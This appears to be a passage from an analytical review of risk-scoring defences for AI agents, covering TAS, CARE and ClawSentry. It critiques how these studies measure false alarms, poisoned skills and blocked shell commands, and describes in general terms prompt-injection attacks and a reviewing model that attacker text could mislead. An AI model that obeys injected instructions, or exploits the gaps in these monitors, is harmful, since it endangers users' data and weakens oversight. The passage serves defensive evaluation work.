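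Pan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 36.7% and a false negative rate of 3.9% for TAS on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o. For every system they compare, the "false positive rate" exactly equals the share of user tasks the agent failed to complete, and the "false negative rate" exactly equals the attack success rate. The figures therefore don't seem to measure how often a system wrongly flags harmless actions or misses harmful ones, as false positive and false negative rates should.

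| Defence | "False positives": user tasks not completed | "False negatives": attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| Progent | 37.3% | 46.5% |
| DRIFT | 69.4% | 15.8% |
| Firewalls | 47.2% | 12.7% |
| GuardAgent | 65.1% | 5.0% |
| Sentinel | 89.8% | 5.0% |
| TAS | 36.7% | 3.9% |

The problem is visible in the first row, which lists a false positive rate of 43.3% for an agent with no defence. That agent never flags anything, so its true false positive rate is zero, and it failed those tasks for other reasons.

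On the tasks tested, TAS still stopped more attacks than any of the other defences and let the agent finish more tasks. The gain was smaller with GPT-5.2, a newer model. Attacks on it succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% with TAS, while task completion hardly changed.

Another experiment tested whether the focus on the tail matters. On a different benchmark, direct injections against GPT-4o succeeded 55.5% of the time with no defense, 40.4% with TAS, and 71.8% when Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure in TAS with an ordinary average. A weaker score shouldn't make an agent easier to attack than no score, so something other than the change of measure probably contributed to the difference between the two TAS results.

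### Scoring shell commands

CARE gives a cleaner test of a score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, score shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer's operating system, just before an agent runs them:

score = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure

Each term runs from 0 to 1. "Meaning" covers the kind of command, "path" the files it touches, "pattern" known attack techniques, and "structure" signs such as disguised code. CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if it shows certain strong warning signs and otherwise refers it to a language model.

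The main test used 220 dangerous commands, mostly from two public collections of attacks, and 329 safe ones, mostly from a collection of ordinary commands. The "dangerous" and "safe" labels came from the source collections. CARE caught 167 of the dangerous commands (75.9%) and blocked three of the safe ones (0.9%).

Even with a low false alarm rate, most of CARE's blocks can be mistakes when dangerous commands are rare. In an example from Liu and colleagues, 1% of 10,000 commands are dangerous. CARE would catch 76 of those 100 commands but also block about 90 harmless ones. On safe commands paired with three outside collections of attacks, its false alarm rate rose to between 8.1% and 13.0%. At those rates, it would block about 800 to 1,300 of the harmless commands in the example.

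The weights and the cut-off also matter a lot. The table gives results for a version of CARE that blocks everything in the middle band without querying a model.

| Setting | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights, cut-off 0.15 | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| Equal weights | 76.8% | 2.7% |
| Most weight on meaning (0.6) | 96.8% | 23.1% |
| Most weight on pattern (0.6) | 55.9% | 1.8% |
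| Published weights, cut-off 0.10 | 96.8% | 23.1% |
| Published weights, cut-off 0.30 | 35.9% | 1.5% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.10 catches 46 more dangerous commands and blocks 70 more safe ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues chose their settings using a separate set of 1,313 commands, which is better than relying on intuition. They still call the score "an auditable risk heuristic, not a learned probability".

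They also came closer to measuring harm by running 600 commands that a language model had written in response to attack requests. Without a guard, 449 of them ran successfully in a sandbox. The version of CARE that never asks a model let 224 through, and the full version let 315 through because its model approved some commands that had scored in the middle band. A command that runs without an error hasn't necessarily done damage, so this test still measures harm only indirectly.

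### A score inside a larger system

*ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a score to decide which of an agent's actions need closer review. The score starts with the highest of three measures of an action's danger, to avoid counting the same danger more than once. It then adds points for recent risky behaviour and for an untrusted setting, and increases the total if there are signs of injection.

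ClawSentry also reviews skills before an agent uses them. Wang and colleagues tested this review on 101 skills, labelling each as toxic or clean according to the benchmark it came from. With MiniMax M2.7 as the reviewing model, ClawSentry caught all 48 toxic skills and accepted 49 of the 53 clean ones. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 43 and accepted 50. The totals are similar, but they don't show whether the two models made mistakes on the same skills.

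For complete agents, the ground truth was what the agent did. On the SkillsSafety benchmark, a program with fixed rules checked whether each attack had worked. Attack success rates were 33.5–49.7% for five unprotected agents and fell to 9.1–15.0% with ClawSentry. A second benchmark, SkillInject, used a language model as the judge, so that model's errors could affect the results.

Wang and colleagues also show why failed tasks are a poor measure of false alarms. On 60 tasks, an agent completed 50.0% with a clean skill, 31.7% with a poisoned version of the skill and no defence, and 25.0% with the poisoned version and ClawSentry. The attack accounts for 18.3 of the 25 percentage points lost, so attributing the whole fall to ClawSentry would greatly exaggerate how often it blocks legitimate work.

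These results are good for the system as a whole, but they are weak evidence for its score. Wang and colleagues removed the skill review and the memory of blocked actions in separate tests, and attacks succeeded more often each time. They report no test with the score removed. The attacks were also written without knowledge of ClawSentry, and adaptive attackers have done much better against other defences.

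### Does the yes-or-no test separate agents?

A yes-or-no test avoids arithmetic on grades, but it helps little in setting priorities if nearly every agent gets the same answer. Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills and found all three parts of the lethal trifecta in 628 (10%). The test therefore separates skills, and it flags few enough for people to read.

It separates complete agents less well. Most of Bernstein's adapters for coding agents, for example, have all three tags by default. A skill also adds to what the agent can already do, and an agent may have many skills. If each skill had an independent 10% chance of containing the trifecta, an agent with ten skills would have about a 65% chance of having at least one such skill. The chance that the agent as a whole had the trifecta would be higher, because one skill might supply the private data and another the way to send it out.

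A test that fails most agents could still be right if most agents are dangerous. But the skill scan doesn't show whether the test predicts harm, because Pandey and colleagues found a possible route for stealing data in those 628 skills but did not observe any theft.

### Scores for deciding where to look

Even if a score isn't a probability, it can help a firm that has time to review only a quarter of its skills, as long as most of the dangerous ones rank near the top. In the exposure scan, the 1,621 highest-scoring skills were 26% of the total but included 93% of those with a suspicious or malicious verdict. The true share of dangerous skills among them may be lower, because the same scanner produced both the scores and the verdicts.

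The same idea works for actions. Across 300 test runs, ClawSentry handled 8,310 events and made 1,150 requests for review by a language model, or about 14 for every 100 events. A firm could use CARE's score to decide when to ask a person for approval. In the example with 10,000 commands, that person would see about 166 requests, of which 76 would be dangerous. This is far less work than reading every command, but it helps only if the person refuses the dangerous ones.

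But a low score shouldn't count as permission, because in the same example 24 dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them. The firm could find out what its score misses by checking a random sample of low-scoring actions.

### Why scores should not override fixed prohibitions

A total score can be too low to block a command even when one fact should be enough to block it. In CARE's formula, the path term adds at most 0.3, but blocking a command takes 0.35, so CARE would never block a command only because it opens a file of passwords. Liu and colleagues therefore added a fixed rule that blocks any command in the middle band that touches a secret file or changes a protected one, without calling the model. When they switched this rule off, the share of dangerous commands that CARE caught fell from 75.9% to 70.0%, and false alarms did not fall.

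ClawSentry has a similar safeguard. A reviewing model can raise an action's risk but can't cancel a serious finding by the fixed rules. This matters because the model may read text written by an attacker, which could lead it to rate a dangerous action as safe.

Whether an action is risky is also a separate question from whether it is permitted. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that each tool call needs its own check of whether the right person authorised that action for that task. They apply this to low-risk reading as well as to actions with serious consequences. On this view, an employee who isn't allowed to see the payroll still isn't allowed to see it when an agent rates the request as low risk.

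Fixed rules also lead to mistakes. In the main test, CARE would have blocked three harmless file transfers if it had not asked a model about the middle band, though the same step let more attacks through in the sandbox. A firm should therefore keep its prohibitions few and specific. The inbox firm could forbid its assistant from sending a customer's record to anyone outside the firm except that customer, whatever the score, and use the score to choose which other emails a person should check.
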